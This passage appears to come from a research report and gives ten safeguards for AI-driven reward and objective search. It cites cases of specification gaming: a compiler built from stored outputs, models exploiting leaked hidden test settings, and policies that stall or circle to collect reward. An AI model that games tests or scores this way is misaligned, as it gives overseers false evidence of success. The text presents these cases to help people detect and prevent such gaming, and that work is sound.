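1. Freeze the selection score before the search begins. If it has to change, score old and new designs under both versions. This kind of comparison helped to explain the drop in purity in SAGA's chemical task.

2. Attack the frozen score. Include a policy that does nothing, one that stalls and one that reaches the goal in an unacceptable way. The empty chemical process and the backward-hopping humanoid both exposed flaws that ordinary results could hide.

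3. Hide at least one other measure from the proposer, and do not use it to choose winners. SpecBench's hidden tests exposed the compiler made from stored outputs. Check the prompt, documentation and shared files for leaks too. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, 3 of 12 task specifications disclosed the hidden test settings, and at least one model exploited each leak. When the researchers removed a leak in a controlled experiment, programs that had seemed to generalise failed.

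4. Let the proposer see a summary of training. Hiding too much has a cost, since Eureka did clearly worse on one group of tasks when the summary contained only F.

5. Require a person to approve every new objective in F and every change to its weights. SAGA's simplicity objective, which gave full marks to an empty process, shows why this could matter. The rule itself rests on argument alone. SAGA's co-pilot mode comes closest to a test, but scientists there could also propose objectives, so the results do not isolate the effect of approval.

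6. For the reward R, have a person review the winner of each round, since a search can produce hundreds of candidates. The reviewer should look first for terms that a policy can collect on every step and for weight changes that could make stalling pay. A small bonus of this kind taught the DoorKey agent to walk in circles. Limiting review to the winners rests on argument alone.

7. Watch recordings of the winning policy, together with measurements such as contact force. A recording was enough to show that the cube-stacking arm never let go, but not how hard the scratching robot pressed.

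8. Train the final reward again with new seeds before trusting its score. LIMEN's best candidate for the arm task did much worse when the researchers did this.

9. For every candidate, log the code, the prompt, the seeds, the value of each term, F, and the reason for keeping or rejecting it. Include the episode length and discount factor, because they can decide whether hovering pays.

10. Log the hidden measure for each round's winner, and stop the search if F keeps rising while the hidden measure falls. In the earlier study of kernel optimisation, the gap between apparent and real improvements widened as the search went on. The stopping rule rests on argument alone, and a noisy hidden measure could end a good search too early.
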